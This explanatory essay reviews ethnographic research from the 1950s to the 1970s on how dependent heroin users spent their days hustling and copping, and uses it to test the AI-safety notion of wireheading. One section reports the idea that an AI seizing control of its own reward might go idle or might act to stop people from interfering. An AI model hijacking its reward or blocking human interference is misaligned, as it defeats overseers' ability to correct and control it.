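# Street ethnographies of heroin users' daily search for supply, and the idea that an agent with hijacked reward goes idle

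## Heroin dependence, street fieldwork and the image of the idle user

Heroin is an opioid made from morphine. People who take it regularly come to need it, and most of them can buy it only from illegal sellers, at high prices. From the 1950s on, sociologists and anthropologists, at first mostly in the United States, went to the streets where users lived and bought the drug, and recorded what they did all day. Many of the users they met had little time to spare because they were raising money, looking for a seller or avoiding the police.

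That finding contradicted the accepted view. Sociologists had classed heavy drug users among people who had stopped competing in society, and doctors had described heroin as a way of avoiding life's demands. More recently, the busy heroin user has become an example in arguments about what an artificial intelligence does once its reward has been hijacked. Both disputes depend on how a regular user spends the day, and the drug itself determines much of that routine.

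### Tolerance, withdrawal and the nod

An injection of heroin brings a rush of pleasure and then, often, the nod, a drowsy state in which users drift between consciousness and semiconsciousness, according to health advice from CSU Chico, a Californian university. A user on the nod looks much like the popular idea of a heroin user, slumped and wanting nothing. Ferguson, Lennox and Lettieri (1974), in *Drugs and Addict Lifestyles*, a volume of research summaries for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, report that the writer Seymour Fiddle saw the nod as "the end of striving". Fiddle added that the state is temporary and that users find it increasingly hard to reach.

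Heroin users develop tolerance, which *The harm produced by Addiction to Analgesic Drugs* (Vogel and Isbell, 1950) defines as the shrinking effect of the same dose when a person repeats it, or equivalently the need for a larger dose to get the original effect. Physical dependence develops alongside tolerance, as the body changes so that the person must keep taking the drug to stay well. A dependent user is someone who takes heroin regularly enough to fall ill without it, and this illness is called withdrawal.

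In 1950 nobody knew the mechanism of withdrawal, but Vogel and Isbell thought one hypothesis fitted the facts best. Morphine provokes responses in the body that oppose its effects, repeated doses strengthen these responses, and they continue unopposed when the drug is removed. This would explain why withdrawal so often looks like the reverse of the drug's effects. Morphine lowers body temperature and narrows the pupils, while withdrawal brings fever and wide pupils. Some doctors had attributed the whole illness to anxiety or pretence. Vogel and Isbell countered by citing experiments on dogs with severed spinal cords, in which signs of dependence appeared even in the paralysed legs.

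Morphine withdrawal follows a fairly regular timetable. A patient who stops after a month or more on large daily doses shows few signs for the first 8 to 16 hours, apart from restless sleep. Yawning, sweating and a running nose and eyes begin at 12 to 18 hours. During the second day, waves of gooseflesh make the skin look like a plucked turkey's, and Vogel and Isbell trace the phrase "cold turkey" to this resemblance. Muscles begin to twitch at about 36 hours, followed by cramps, vomiting and diarrhoea. Symptoms are worst between 48 and 72 hours, and after five to ten days the patient is shaky but nearly well. Heroin withdrawal is just as severe but faster, usually beginning within twelve hours of the last dose and peaking after one or two days.

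The beginning of this sequence matters most for a user's day, since one more dose ends the illness at any point. *Yoga as an Adjunct for Management of Opioid Dependence Syndrome*, a case report from India, describes an unemployed 33-year-old pharmacist who came to feel ill six to nine hours after each dose. At that rate a person needs three or four doses a day and wakes up either sick or about to be. Tolerance also raises the cost. The pharmacist's daily amount more than doubled, and at one stage he spent about 90% of his income on heroin. This is one case, and the interval varies with the size and strength of the dose, but anyone dependent on a short-acting opioid faces a similar schedule.

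Users have to obtain each of those doses. They call finding a seller and buying the drug "copping," and raising money or drugs outside a regular job, legally or illegally, "the hustle." Vogel and Isbell observed that people tolerant to opiates show no outward sign of intoxication, keep good muscle control and can go on working if they are motivated enough, though they get less done. Users spend some hours of the day in the nod, if they can still reach it, and some in early withdrawal. In between, dependent users have time for both copping and hustling and are physically able to do a good deal, but what they actually do cannot be inferred from pharmacology.

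### Watching users where they live and buy

In street ethnography, researchers observe and interview drug users where they live and buy drugs, over months or years. The term came into common use by the mid-1970s, according to *Technologies for Understanding and Preventing Substance Abuse and Addiction* (1994), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of the US Congress. Most drug ethnographies of the 1960s dealt with heroin. A fieldworker typically gets an introduction, becomes a familiar face, and then talks to the same people repeatedly while observing their daily activities.

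Most earlier knowledge of heroin users came from hospitals and prisons, where they cannot go out each day to search for heroin. In the experiment reported in *Effect of a cycle of addiction to intravenous heroin*, for example, subjects received four injections a day on a fixed schedule. For the first 28 days every injection was a placebo, which gave the experimenters a baseline for measuring the heroin's effects. This is an excellent way to learn what the drug does to the body, but because the staff supplied all the heroin, a subject had no reason to do more than lie on his bed between injections.

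Patients and prisoners also have reasons to keep quiet. The sociologist Alfred Lindesmith interviewed about 70 users in Chicago in the 1930s and 1940s, some 30 of them repeatedly, and found them through personal referrals. Ferguson and colleagues recount that he decided against prison interviews because inmates were said to be reluctant to incriminate themselves, and that he did not go through the police for fear of losing his subjects' confidence. For a later study in the same volume, Carl Chambers and W. J. Russell Taylor tested the urine of 40 patients in May 1969 at a Philadelphia clinic that prescribed methadone, a long-acting opioid that staves off heroin withdrawal. They found that 82.5% had taken at least one other drug. The patients had not volunteered this to their counsellors, and the researchers concluded that the interviewers' clinical judgments were wrong at least 70% of the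 time.

Users on the street can also lie, and no laboratory tests their accounts. Fieldworkers can check some of what they hear by being there. If a man says he was out stealing all morning, for example, a fieldworker may have seen him on the corner at ten o'clock. But much of a hustle takes place out of sight, where fieldworkers can't check it.

Another weakness of the method is that it tends to miss idle users, because fieldworkers meet the people who are out and about. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that most drug ethnography had concentrated on groups whose lives centred on drugs or crime, partly because such people are easy to find, and that some ethnographers admitted they found this work more adventurous. The agency called illicit narcotic use by doctors and nurses well documented, but said that the ethnographic literature covered other solitary use poorly, such as the unsupervised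 use of prescription drugs. A heroin user who has a good supply and stays indoors would probably be easy to miss as well. Users themselves say that such people exist. A 38-year-old New Yorker who took heroin regularly distinguished himself from the "abuser", the man who "sits in the drug house and shoots all day long".

### The user as a dropout

The best-known theoretical account of the idle user comes from Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), a paper that barely discusses drugs. Merton set out to explain why some social structures push people into breaking rules. He argued that American society holds out the same goal of success to everyone, above all financial success, but prescribes means of reaching it that are not open to everyone. Individuals can accept or reject the goal, and accept or reject the means. Those who keep the goal but reject the approved means, such as professional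 thieves, are innovators. Those who reject both are in retreat. Merton thought this response was the rarest, and included in it some of the activities of psychotics, outcasts, vagrants, "chronic drunkards and drug addicts". He described such people as "in the society but not of it".

The retreatist view is that heavy drug users have given up on society's goals and withdrawn from effort. According to Merton, this happens when a person has accepted both the goal and the rules, but can't reach the goal by lawful means and is kept by his conscience from using unlawful ones. He escapes the conflict by abandoning both the goal and the means, which leads to "defeatism, quietism and resignation".

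Merton hedged the claim more than later readers tend to remember. His categories describe how people act in particular situations, and he warned against reading them as types of personality. In a footnote he called his list of retreatists "elliptical" because drug users and the others on it may hold to the values of their own circle, or to some conventional values, and to that extent do not belong in the category. If fieldworkers found users who competed for standing among other users, those users would fall outside the category under Merton's own footnote.

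A further difficulty is that the mechanism produces retreat in people whose scruples stop them from stealing, whereas a dependent user who steals every day to pay for heroin has plainly overcome those scruples. Cloward and Ohlin offered a way round this in *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960). They argued that illegal careers have barriers too, because a young man needs contacts and training to make a living from crime, just as he does in a lawful trade. Some try both routes, fail at both, and may end up in a subculture built around drugs. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Illegitimate Opportunity Structures Social Class and Crime* still call them "double failures". The revised theory no longer depends on scruples, but it assumes that users are bad at crime, which is not obviously true of someone who has paid for his heroin by theft for several years.

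Lindesmith raised a different objection, that the retreatist theory does not account for addicted doctors, users who are successful criminals, or users in eminent and responsible positions. In his view, addiction was common in both the slums and the medical profession because narcotics were easy to get there, so he did not need a shared personality or a shared defeat to explain it.

### Heroin as an escape from life

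Doctors held a similar view. Vogel and Isbell quoted the physician Lawrence Kolb, who held that large doses of opiates sap energy and lessen ambition, and that the resulting contentment makes people neglect their work, so that they "tend to become idlers". On this view, the drug leads users to put off every difficulty until tomorrow. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a blunter version of the belief, that heroin offers "in short, an escape from life". Edward Preble and John Casey disputed that view after their fieldwork in New York in the 1960s. In 1962 the US Supreme Court described the addicted person as "one of the walking dead". Brecher (1972), in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs*, thought the phrase might well fit many users who lived with high prices, vigorous policing and repeated imprisonment.

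The clinical writers had noticed the hustle. On the same page as Kolb's idlers, Vogel and Isbell explain that illegal heroin is so expensive that most users must turn to illegal pursuits to pay for it. They also reproduce a definition of addiction from a committee of the US National Research Council, in which finding the means to keep taking the drug becomes an important motive in the person's life. Someone with that motive and a daily bill to meet is hardly idle in the ordinary sense. These doctors probably meant that users were unproductive, since they complained of lost "social productivity" and a "parasitic existence", which could describe even a user exhausted by the search for heroin.

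Older studies also found that many users held ordinary jobs. *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* cites Bingham Dai's survey of 1,887 opiate users in Chicago between 1929 and 1933, more than four-fifths of whom worked in conventional occupations. It also cites John O'Donnell's study of 266 users in Kentucky, published in 1969, in which over nine-tenths of the men who received their drugs legally were working effectively. A user's work record typically improved after he found a stable source. A steady supply may have made the work possible, or doctors may have been more willing to prescribe to men with jobs.

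Dole and Nyswander (1967), in *Heroin Addiction*, doubted the theory that people take heroin to escape reality, based on their patients in New York. They had admitted 304 heroin users to treatment with steady daily methadone. Almost all had previously lived by theft or something like it, but about 70% of those who had been in the programme for six months or more were now in work or at school. Dole and Nyswander asked how these people were managing to face reality now if they had taken heroin because they could not. The patients could easily have lived passively on public support, but in general they did not. The result deserves some caution because the programme took volunteers aged 20 to 40 and turned away those with psychosis or serious illness. Methadone at these doses also blocked the pleasure of heroin, so the patients were free of withdrawal but did not have the reward itself readily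 available.

### Wireheading and the agent that stops

Writing on artificial intelligence has a parallel idea about idleness, called wireheading. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of advanced AI, an agent wireheads when something stimulates its reward mechanism directly, so that it gets the reward without achieving any of its goals in the world. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains could press a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. AISafety.info reports that some of them pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Such a rat is a reward-hijacked agent, meaning a person, animal or machine whose behaviour has come to serve a reward signal that no longer tracks what evolution or a designer fitted it to track.

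An AI system might do something similar by taking control of its own reward and setting it to the maximum. AISafety.info raises the possibility that the system would then "simply stop doing anything", which would be harmless, and the worse possibility that a powerful system would act to prevent people from interfering. The argument for stopping is that an agent that acts only to raise its reward has no reason to act once the reward can go no higher. This assumes a secured supply, a source of reward that continues without further effort by the agent. Even the rats did not quite have one, since they had to keep pressing. Heroin also appears in this literature as an emblem of empty contentment, as in a family of thought experiments in which an AI ordered to make humans happy pumps them full of it.

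Unlike the people in that thought experiment, most dependent heroin users need another dose within hours, and someone has to find it and pay for it. What they do in those hours is evidence about whether capture by a reward makes an agent inactive, a question that can't be answered from Merton's categories or from the rats.

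## New York in the 1960s: Preble and Casey's "Taking Care of Business"

The best-known account of how dependent users fill those hours is *Taking Care of Business*, a paper on the street lives of lower-class heroin users in New York, which the anthropologist Edward Preble and John Casey published in March 1969. According to the summary by Ferguson and colleagues, these users were engaged seven days a week in activities and relationships that were meaningful, challenging, adventurous and rewarding, rather than escaping life.

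A fieldworker can see that users are busy, but Preble and Casey had much less evidence for the interpretation that users find the activity rewarding.

### Preble and the gangs

Preble first encountered heroin users by accident. His colleague Bruce Johnson recounts this in a tribute appended to *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* by Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues (1983), the report on a later project the two men led in Harlem. As a graduate student at Columbia University with five children to support, Preble held several jobs at once. One was running an after-school centre on Manhattan's Upper East Side, where he had to keep the peace between street gangs. When he returned from his summer holiday in 1957, he found the gang members who had fought the year before quiet, peaceful and rather sleepy. He was pleased with his effect on them until he discovered that they were taking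 heroin.

Preble's first impression of heroin users was close to the doctors' picture of the contented idler. He changed his mind by staying in touch with these young men. Over the next 25 years he put some of them up in his house when they were out of work, spoke for them in court, telephoned them in prison and became godfather to many of their children. Some grew up to be safecrackers, hijackers or loan sharks, many became heroin users, and others found ordinary jobs. Former inmates of Sing Sing held an annual dinner, and Preble was the only outsider they regularly invited.

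Johnson calls Preble the "grandfather" of ethnographic research on drugs. Preble later pioneered interviewing users in a rented storefront in their own neighbourhood, and his work made ethnography a lasting part of New York State's drug research. His friendships with users let him compare what a man told him with what he had learned about him over the years. They may also have biased his view, because those he knew best had been gang members, and several were professional criminals, who are likely to be more enterprising than most users.

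### Four neighbourhoods and a hospital

The paper grew out of a federal grant that funded research on street gangs and drug use from 1962 to 1964, but the prices it reports are from 1969. Preble and Casey interviewed patients at the Drug Addiction Unit of Manhattan State Hospital. They also observed and interviewed people in East Harlem, the Lower East Side, Yorkville and the Bronx district of Claremont. These four communities represented the kinds of neighbourhood that about 85% of the unit's patients came from. About 150 informants from the Irish, Italian, Black and Puerto Rican populations took part voluntarily.

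Preble's method came from anthropology. He watched how people dealt with one another, as Bronisław Malinowski had done in the Pacific and William Foote Whyte had done on the street corners of an Italian district in Boston. He also interviewed each person at length about their life history, a technique he took from the psychoanalyst Abram Kardiner, with whom he had worked closely.

The informants came from a hospital and the streets around its patients' homes, so they aren't a representative sample of the city's heroin users. Users who had a private doctor, or enough money to avoid public hospitals, had little chance of entering the study by either route. Ferguson and colleagues list the informants' ages and sexes as unspecified, so the findings can't be broken down by either.

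### How heroin became expensive

Preble and Casey opened with a history of heroin in New York that largely explains why users were so busy by the 1960s. Between the world wars, most of the city's users were entertainers, musicians, racketeers or gangsters. The Second World War cut the smuggling routes, and heroin use almost stopped for about five years. From 1947 it slowly spread again among Black and Puerto Rican New Yorkers and other people in poor districts, most of them in their twenties and thirties.

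Teenagers began using heroin around 1951. The first in a neighbourhood was always a tough, sophisticated and respected boy, usually a gang leader. These boys were near the top of the street hierarchy when they started, which fits badly with Cloward and Ohlin's picture of drug users as young men who have failed at both crime and lawful work. Heroin prices began to rise in the same years, and because many teenagers earned little or nothing, they stole more.

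In 1957 the criminal syndicate that had handled most of the city's heroin officially withdrew from the trade, and independent dealers moved in. Then, in November 1961, supplies ran short. Brecher reprints Preble and Casey's account of this "panic". It lasted only a few weeks, but dealers doubled or tripled their prices and diluted the heroin further, and some made as much as ten times their usual profit. By the time supplies recovered, dealers had learned that people would pay a high price for poor heroin. Prices kept rising, helped by about two smaller panics a year. In 1969 an average habit cost about $20 a day, up from $2 twenty years earlier.

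A user with an ordinary job could probably have paid for heroin out of his wages when it cost $2 a day. At $20 a day he needed $140 a week for heroin alone, which almost no one in the neighbourhoods Preble studied could afford. The increase came from the sellers' side of the market, so users could become busier without becoming a different sort of people.

### From the importer to the five-dollar bag

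Preble and Casey traced the price of heroin through at least six levels of sale. An importer could buy a kilogram of 80% heroin in Europe for $5,000, and it would eventually sell for about a million dollars on the street in $5 bags. They described the following chain as typical but said it had many variations.

| Seller | What he pays | How far he dilutes it | What he charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | $5,000 for a kilogram in Europe | Not at all | $20,000 for the kilogram |
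| "Kilo connection" | $20,000 for the kilogram | Makes two units out of one | About $10,000 for half a kilogram |
| "Connection" or "ounce man" | About $10,000 for half a kilogram | Makes two out of one | $700 an ounce |
| "Dealer in weight" | $700 an ounce | May make three out of one | $500 for a "piece", or street ounce |
| Street dealer | $500 a piece | Makes two out of one | $80 for a bundle of 25 bags |
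| "Juggler" | $80 a bundle | Little or not at all | About $5 a bag |

The usual adulterants were milk sugar, quinine and mannite, a mild laxative. From the "connection" downwards, sellers also gave short weight. An ounce had once meant 25 to 30 level teaspoons, but by the late 1960s it meant 16 to 20. Brecher attributes the long chain to the danger of arrest, since with so many levels each person has to deal with only a few others he knows and trusts. The dealer in weight is the first person in the chain who runs a serious risk of arrest. He is also the first who may take heroin himself, though he usually doesn't, while the juggler always does.

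The heroin that reached users was very weak. By Preble and Casey's generous estimate, a $5 bag held 90 milligrams of powder, most of it adulterant. If every seller diluted the heroin as the table describes, one kilogram would become 24, and the strength would drop from 80% to just over 3%, or about 3 milligrams of heroin in a bag. Some sellers must have diluted it less. Brecher cites a nationwide estimate of 40 milligrams of heroin a day for $20, or 10 milligrams per $5. For someone who took one bag at a time, the four bags that $20 bought were barely enough to hold off withdrawal for a day.

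### Making a living

Preble and Casey argued that heroin was so expensive and so weak that a street user had to devote himself entirely to an economic career. Virtually all the users in these neighbourhoods regularly committed crimes to pay for the drug. The most common criminal occupation was "flat-footed hustling", the street term for being willing to commit almost any crime for money. It usually brought in cash, which was easy to hide and which a heroin seller would take at once, whereas a thief who stole goods had to sell them first, at a discount.

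Because he sells stolen goods at a discount, a thief with a $20 habit must steal $50 to $100 worth to support it. He usually steals outside his own neighbourhood, which Preble and Casey attributed to the better pickings in richer districts, not to loyalty to his neighbours. He then has to get the goods home, find buyers, and use the proceeds to buy heroin. The next day he has to do it again. His neighbours get cheap merchandise, and Preble and Casey considered him an important figure in the economy of the slums.

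Preble and Casey estimated that heroin users in New York stole $1 million a day in money and goods, and called the figure conservative. The estimate does not seem unreasonable. 10,000 users stealing $100 a day each, or 20,000 stealing $50, would reach that total, and Brecher gives a national total of at least 250,000 dependent users.

Other users, called jugglers, sold heroin. A juggler paid $80 for a bundle of 25 bags and had to sell 16 of them at $5 each to afford the next bundle, which left nine to use or sell for cash. People on the street described him as always high and always short of money. If business was slow, he started to feel ill or impatient and used some of the heroin he was supposed to sell, and then he couldn't buy the next bundle. One informant called him a "non-hustling dope fiend who is always messing the money up". A juggler was doing well if he had cab fare to his supplier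 left over after a round of sales.

He also has to deal with robbery by other users and with the police. Brecher cites a 1967 consultants' report that estimated that one street seller in seven went to prison each year. When a seller was imprisoned, his friends and customers competed to take over his supplier, because they much preferred selling heroin to stealing to buy it.

Of all the users in the paper, the juggler comes closest to having a supply he doesn't have to look for, because he carries heroin for most of the day. But he can maintain that supply only by selling most of it, so he depends on the market as much as his customers do.

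When tolerance made his habit too expensive, a user might check himself into a hospital to come off the drug. A stay of about three weeks could qualify him for welfare payments, but more often than not he left after a week or so, when his tolerance had dropped far enough to make the habit affordable again. This was a fairly shrewd way to manage costs. Some of the patients Preble and Casey interviewed at Manhattan State had probably come in because their habits had outgrown their earnings, so they would have been under more financial pressure than most users in the weeks before the interviews.

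### How many users lived like this

There is good evidence that many users were busy. Preble had worked on these streets for twelve years, and the prices alone make idleness implausible for most people, since a poor man who needs $20 a day has to do something every day to get it. It is less certain how many hours this took, because interviews and observation of this kind don't produce a count, and a man who spends three hours stealing and six hours standing about may remember the whole day as work.

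"Virtually all" is harder to defend. *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use* cites a study of 555 former street users in treatment in New York, all of whom had held a full-time job for at least three months while dependent on heroin. The researchers had looked for people who had worked, so the study shows that there were hundreds of them but not how common they were. Some may well have stolen too.

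Richard Brotman and Alfred Freedman's study of 253 male patients is a better guide to proportions. The men had entered the narcotics wards of Metropolitan Hospital, also in New York, in 1962 and 1963. Brotman and Freedman rated each man on his involvement in crime and in conventional life. On their strictest criteria, as Ferguson and colleagues report, 81% were "hustlers", heavily involved in crime and not significantly in conventional life. This supports Preble and Casey's account for the large majority. But another 12% were "uninvolved", with no significant part in either, and look much more like the dropouts of the retreatist view.

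Fieldwork in Chicago suggests that other people supported some users, whereas Preble and Casey's arithmetic assumes that a user has to raise his own $20. In 1969 Patrick Hughes and his colleagues had a former user keep a log of 127 people, nearly all of them dependent, who frequented one copping area on the South Side. They sorted these people into seven roles, from big dealer to hustler. The hustlers had the lowest standard of living, and most of them did not support themselves by crime but lived with people who provided for them. Chicago was a different market, and the log left out people who bought heroin elsewhere, but a user with someone to provide for him may have had a good deal of free time.

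### Whether the hustle was its own reward

Besides saying that users had to work hard, Preble and Casey concluded that heroin gave lower-class users a motive and a rationale for pursuing "a meaningful life, albeit a socially deviant one", rather than a euphoric escape from the problems of ghetto life. They added that if anyone in the slums was passive, it was the person who accepted and submitted to conditions there. This reverses Merton's scheme by making the law-abiding neighbour the one who has given up.

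One of their reasons was the lack of anything better. They thought slum conditions did such damage to families and individuals that a young person was very unlikely ever to find a lawful career that was challenging and rewarding. Hustling offered a challenge every day. This explains why someone who found the hustle satisfying might value it, but it doesn't show that users did find it satisfying, because people with few choices often spend their days at work they dislike.

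Users were never discouraged by how little heroin a bag contained, and went on looking for more. They may have been getting something out of the search itself, but avoiding withdrawal would also have been reason enough to go on buying, since a bag too weak to produce much of a nod can still hold off withdrawal for some hours. Preble and Casey also observed that users were always searching for the best quality heroin, which is odd behaviour if the drug was mainly a pretext, although finding a good bag may have been part of the sport. The paper's evidence is consistent with users being driven mainly by the search or by the drug.

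If heroin had suddenly become free, users who hustled only to pay for it should have stopped, while those who hustled for the sake of hustling should have carried on in some form. Preble and Casey could not use this test to separate the two motives, because heroin prices in New York only rose in these years.

Preble and Casey's treatment proposals suggest that they thought the drug itself mattered. They saw the creation of lawful opportunities for a meaningful life as the ultimate solution, and the Manhattan State unit had set up an intensive programme of education and job training for this purpose. Until such opportunities existed, they recommended psychotherapy, self-help groups and vocational training, as well as treatment with substitute opiates or drugs that block heroin's effects. A substitute opiate does not give a person a sense of purpose, so it makes sense as a treatment only if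 the need for the drug drives much of the hustle.

Johnson and colleagues recall that Preble disliked qualifications and thought it far better to make people react strongly than to have them shrug. This may explain some of the gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Johnson judged that research had shown Preble to be "on target, even if not precisely correct" in a later, equally provocative paper about methadone patients and drinking. The same could be said of the claim that heroin users were busy. The claim about meaning is harder to judge because nobody had measured how users felt about their days.

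### What later researchers took from the paper

Johnson credits the paper with a profound influence on how professionals saw heroin users. Walters's *"Taking Care of Business" Updated* borrows its title for a later account of the daily routine of male users. Dembo (1997) assessed the paper's history 28 years after it appeared, in *Review of E. Preble and J. J. Casey, "Taking care of business"*, a seven-page article in a journal on substance use. PubMed, the medical database, indexes the review under personality disorders and socioeconomic factors. The first heading corresponds to the old psychiatric explanation of heroin use, and the second to the kind of explanation that Preble and Casey wanted to put in its place.

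Later work often cites "Taking Care of Business" for its interpretation. *Variations in the Accomplishment of Persistent Heroin Use in Wales*, for instance, cites it on the rewards of heroin use, such as street status, identity, meaning and camaraderie.

Helmer and Vietorisz's *Drug use, the labour market and class conflict* counts *Taking Care of Business* among several studies of the heroin trade which imply that the number of people in it should vary with unemployment and wages. On their account, working-class adolescents drift into hustling when jobs are scarce and welfare payments shrink, because crime is the only income left to them. As indirect support, they cite an earlier finding on juvenile delinquency in general, that a 10% rise in incomes in high-crime urban areas would probably cut delinquency by about 20%. If they are right, better wages should draw people out of hustling even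 if they enjoyed it.

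## Status, careers and planning: other fieldwork from 1957 to 1973

Preble and Casey belonged to a wider movement. From the 1940s to the 1960s, ethnographers who studied drug users largely shifted from asking why people took drugs to asking how they became and stayed involved. Harvey Feldman, who did some of this work, and Michael Aldrich trace the change in Lambert's *The Collection and Interpretation of Data from Hidden Populations* (1990), a volume for the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. They report that several researchers, working independently in different cities, reached much the same conclusion, that taking drugs could raise a person's standing in neighbourhoods that admired risk.

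If so, users had a reason to exert themselves besides the fear of withdrawal. But the studies are better evidence of what users admired than of how they spent their time, and one of the earliest was later used to support the retreatist view.

### Finestone's "cats" in Chicago

Between 1951 and 1953 Harold Finestone interviewed more than 50 Black men who used heroin, all in their late teens or early twenties, from the parts of Chicago where drug use was most common. In 1957 he published "Cats, Kicks, and Color", a composite portrait of them as the "cat". As Ferguson and colleagues summarise it, no one man had every trait of the cat, but each showed several strongly.

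The cat had an aristocratic disdain for regular work, which he left to "squares" because it meant taking orders and following the same routine every day. Instead he had a hustle, which might be petty theft, picking pockets, pool or, the most envied, pimping. He preferred talking people out of their money to using force. He also lived for the "kick", an experience outside ordinary convention, and heroin was the ultimate one. He dressed with care and was often ruinously generous. A smaller group of young white users whom Finestone interviewed put much more emphasis on violence.

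Finestone thought these men were responding to exclusion. They knew what the wider society counted as success, could not take part in its serious business, and made a kind of play out of the alternatives. He accepted that this could look like escape, but thought that calling it escape was a gross oversimplification from the user's own point of view. He also doubted that the play could last, because once a man realised he was dependent, he had to face the conventional opinion of addicts.

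Cloward and Ohlin nevertheless relied on this study for their theory of the "double failure". According to Feldman and Aldrich in Lambert's volume, it was the only empirical description of heroin users that supported them. Their wider theory of delinquency later guided Mobilization for Youth, a New York project that was a trial for the antipoverty programmes of the 1960s. But the cat fits the retreatist category poorly. He rejected the approved way of getting money but still wanted money and the display it paid for, which makes him closer to the innovator in Merton's scheme.

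Feldman and Aldrich have a different complaint. They think Finestone, who held his interviews in an office, mistook the general outlook of poor Black men on the street for something peculiar to heroin users. Saying "bread" for money and liking cool jazz, for example, were common almost everywhere on such streets in the 1950s. If the taste for hustling was also common there, these men may have admired the hustle before they needed it to pay for heroin. This would fit the price of heroin, which was still fairly cheap in the early 1950s, at least in New York. But men who admired hustling did not necessarily do much of it, and Finestone was not on the street to see how much his informants did.

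### Prestige in Oakland and New York

Alan Sutter spent much more time with users. From 1963 to 1966 he talked informally with over 40 heroin users aged 15 to 60 around San Francisco Bay, and with more than 100 adolescents who took other drugs. He also took part in a self-help project for outpatients. He called his 1966 paper "The World of the Righteous Dope Fiend", after a name that some users gave themselves. According to Ferguson and colleagues, a man who called himself this was claiming that he preferred heroin to any other drug, knew more than others about hustles, would never inform on a colleague, and belonged to an elite for life.

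Among these users, prestige depended on the size of a man's habit and his success as a hustler. The two went together because a large habit is expensive, so keeping one up showed that a man had a high income. Users ranked hustlers by their income, ingenuity and versatility. Many hustlers preferred dealing, which paid very well, and nearly all the young ones hoped to become successful pimps, although this was dangerous and competitive. At the bottom were alcoholics and "garbage junkies", who would take any substance available, or who rented hotel rooms and lent out their injecting equipment for a few drops of heroin.

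The Office of Technology Assessment, which places this fieldwork in Oakland, reports that users at the top of the ranking worked hard to maintain their way of life. Sutter rejected the retreatist label. He argued that successful users wanted the same symbols of success as everyone else, and that if they ever retreated, it was when they gave up heroin. Users often saw the whole scene as "one big rat race".

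Nobody's place in the ranking was secure. Sutter's users swung between striking success and misery, and Mac Proctor found something similar in interviews he taped at Exodus House, an East Harlem agency for heroin users, for a paper published in 1971. Wealth there meant the amount of heroin a person could buy or possess, so people rose and fell quickly with their supply. A user who cared about his standing therefore had to keep earning it.

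The weakness of Sutter's portrait is that "righteous dope fiend" was a boast, describing how the most successful users saw themselves or how others wanted to be seen. The man who lent out his needle in a hotel room got heroin with much less effort, and it would help to know how many users like him there were for each successful hustler.

Sutter described how users competed once they were on heroin, while Feldman (1968), in *Ideological Supports to Becoming and Remaining a Heroin Addict*, set out to explain why so many young people in slums first tried it. He had spent six years as a settlement worker, a kind of neighbourhood social worker, on New York's Lower East Side. Boys there admired the "stand-up cat", who was tough and daring and didn't accept that he had to stay poor. When someone like this took up heroin, others copied him. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes Feldman's conclusion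 that heroin was "one route to becoming a 'somebody'" to the people who mattered locally.

In later work Feldman found that young people ranked drugs by how dangerous they were, counting addiction, physical harm and trouble with parents or the police. Taking the riskier drugs raised a user's status within the group. He concluded that threats and scare tactics would only make those drugs look more daring.

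Feldman thought that status was only part of heroin's attraction. A boy who always had to be ready for a fight might find that his first shot relaxed him as nothing had before, so using heroin could both prove him to others and give him a rest from having to prove himself.

Feldman's account is mostly about how people start using heroin. He thought a stand-up cat who became dependent would adopt new principles better suited to a user's life. But his account suggests a difficulty for the other studies. If heroin spread first among the boldest youths in a neighbourhood, as Preble and Casey also reported, the energy that fieldworkers saw in dependent users may have been there before the heroin.

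### Addiction as a career

The sociologist Everett Hughes had made the study of occupations part of sociology, and Howard Becker extended the idea of a career to people who break rules. A career in this sense is the series of roles a person moves through and the identities he takes on and drops along the way. In 1967 Earl Rubington applied the idea to heroin. He wrote that a person "must also quite literally work at becoming and being a drug addict".

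In Rubington's account, as summarised by Ferguson and colleagues, other users teach the newcomer what he needs for this work. He learns how to get the drug, inject it and avoid exposure. He also learns to think of himself as a "junkie", to see outsiders as people to exploit, and to put supporting his habit before any other obligation. Anyone who followed that last rule and had to pay for his own heroin would have little time to be idle.

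Rubington blamed the law for much of this. He argued that the Harrison Act of 1914, the federal law that restricted narcotics, turned users into criminals almost overnight and so pushed them into one another's company. He thought it also encouraged myths about them, including the myth that drugs make people weak and ineffective. He called the resulting career a long-drawn-out "degradation ceremony", whereas Preble and Casey saw the user as adventurous, though the user works hard in both accounts. Rubington's paper is theoretical, so it can't show which description fits more users.

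David Nurco took the comparison with work literally. In a 1972 report from Maryland, he proposed matching users to lawful jobs that drew on what they already did. He thought a street user might make a good messenger or salesman, and a dealer might keep books or run a small business. For a man who keeps a shooting gallery, a place where others come to inject, he suggested work as a nurse's aide, because the man needs to know about drug reactions and handle money. The gallery keeper rarely leaves the house. His customers come to him and pay him a dollar or a small amount of drugs.

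The most developed version of these ideas is the "street addict role", which Richard Stephens and Stephen Levine set out in 1971. They drew on their own observations and on earlier writing about heroin users from minority groups in the slums. The role combined the style of the "cool cat", skill at conning people, and hostility to the society that held the user down. It offered the user an identity, a career and acceptance by his peers. Stephens expanded the idea into a book, *The Street Addict Role* (1991), in which he used commitment to the role to help explain why people keep using heroin.

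They thought that users often chose a harder, illegal way of getting something because it was more exciting, which would make the hustle partly its own reward. They also thought that a user's schedule extended only as far as the next dose, so he made few long-term plans. They warned therapists that a patient might draw up a long-range plan with them and then ignore it, and that many patients treated therapy itself as a hustle. This makes it hard to know how much to believe of what such patients say about themselves.

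### How Agar reconstructed the day

A few hours are long enough to need a lot of planning, and the anthropologist Michael Agar worked out what it involved. For *Ripping and Running* (1973), he studied male patients at the federal drug treatment centre in Lexington, Kentucky, between 1968 and 1970. He had decided he could not follow users on the street, mainly because most of what they did there was illegal. His work was therefore not street ethnography in the strict sense. He had to find ways to study street life from inside a hospital, and Ferguson and colleagues describe three of them.

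Agar began with simulations. For each one, he asked a patient to gather a group of friends, usually three to five men, and recorded them acting out copping and injecting. The men chose a city that at least one of them came from and decided how they had come to be together. Agar collected four tapes and checked in at least three ways whether the behaviour was realistic.

Next he used frame elicitation, a technique from linguistics in which the researcher asks what can fill a gap in a sentence. A frame such as "Before you can cop, you need ___" shows what users themselves think is necessary. Finally, he described hypothetical situations and asked the men what they would do. Changing one condition at a time can show which facts a decision depends on.

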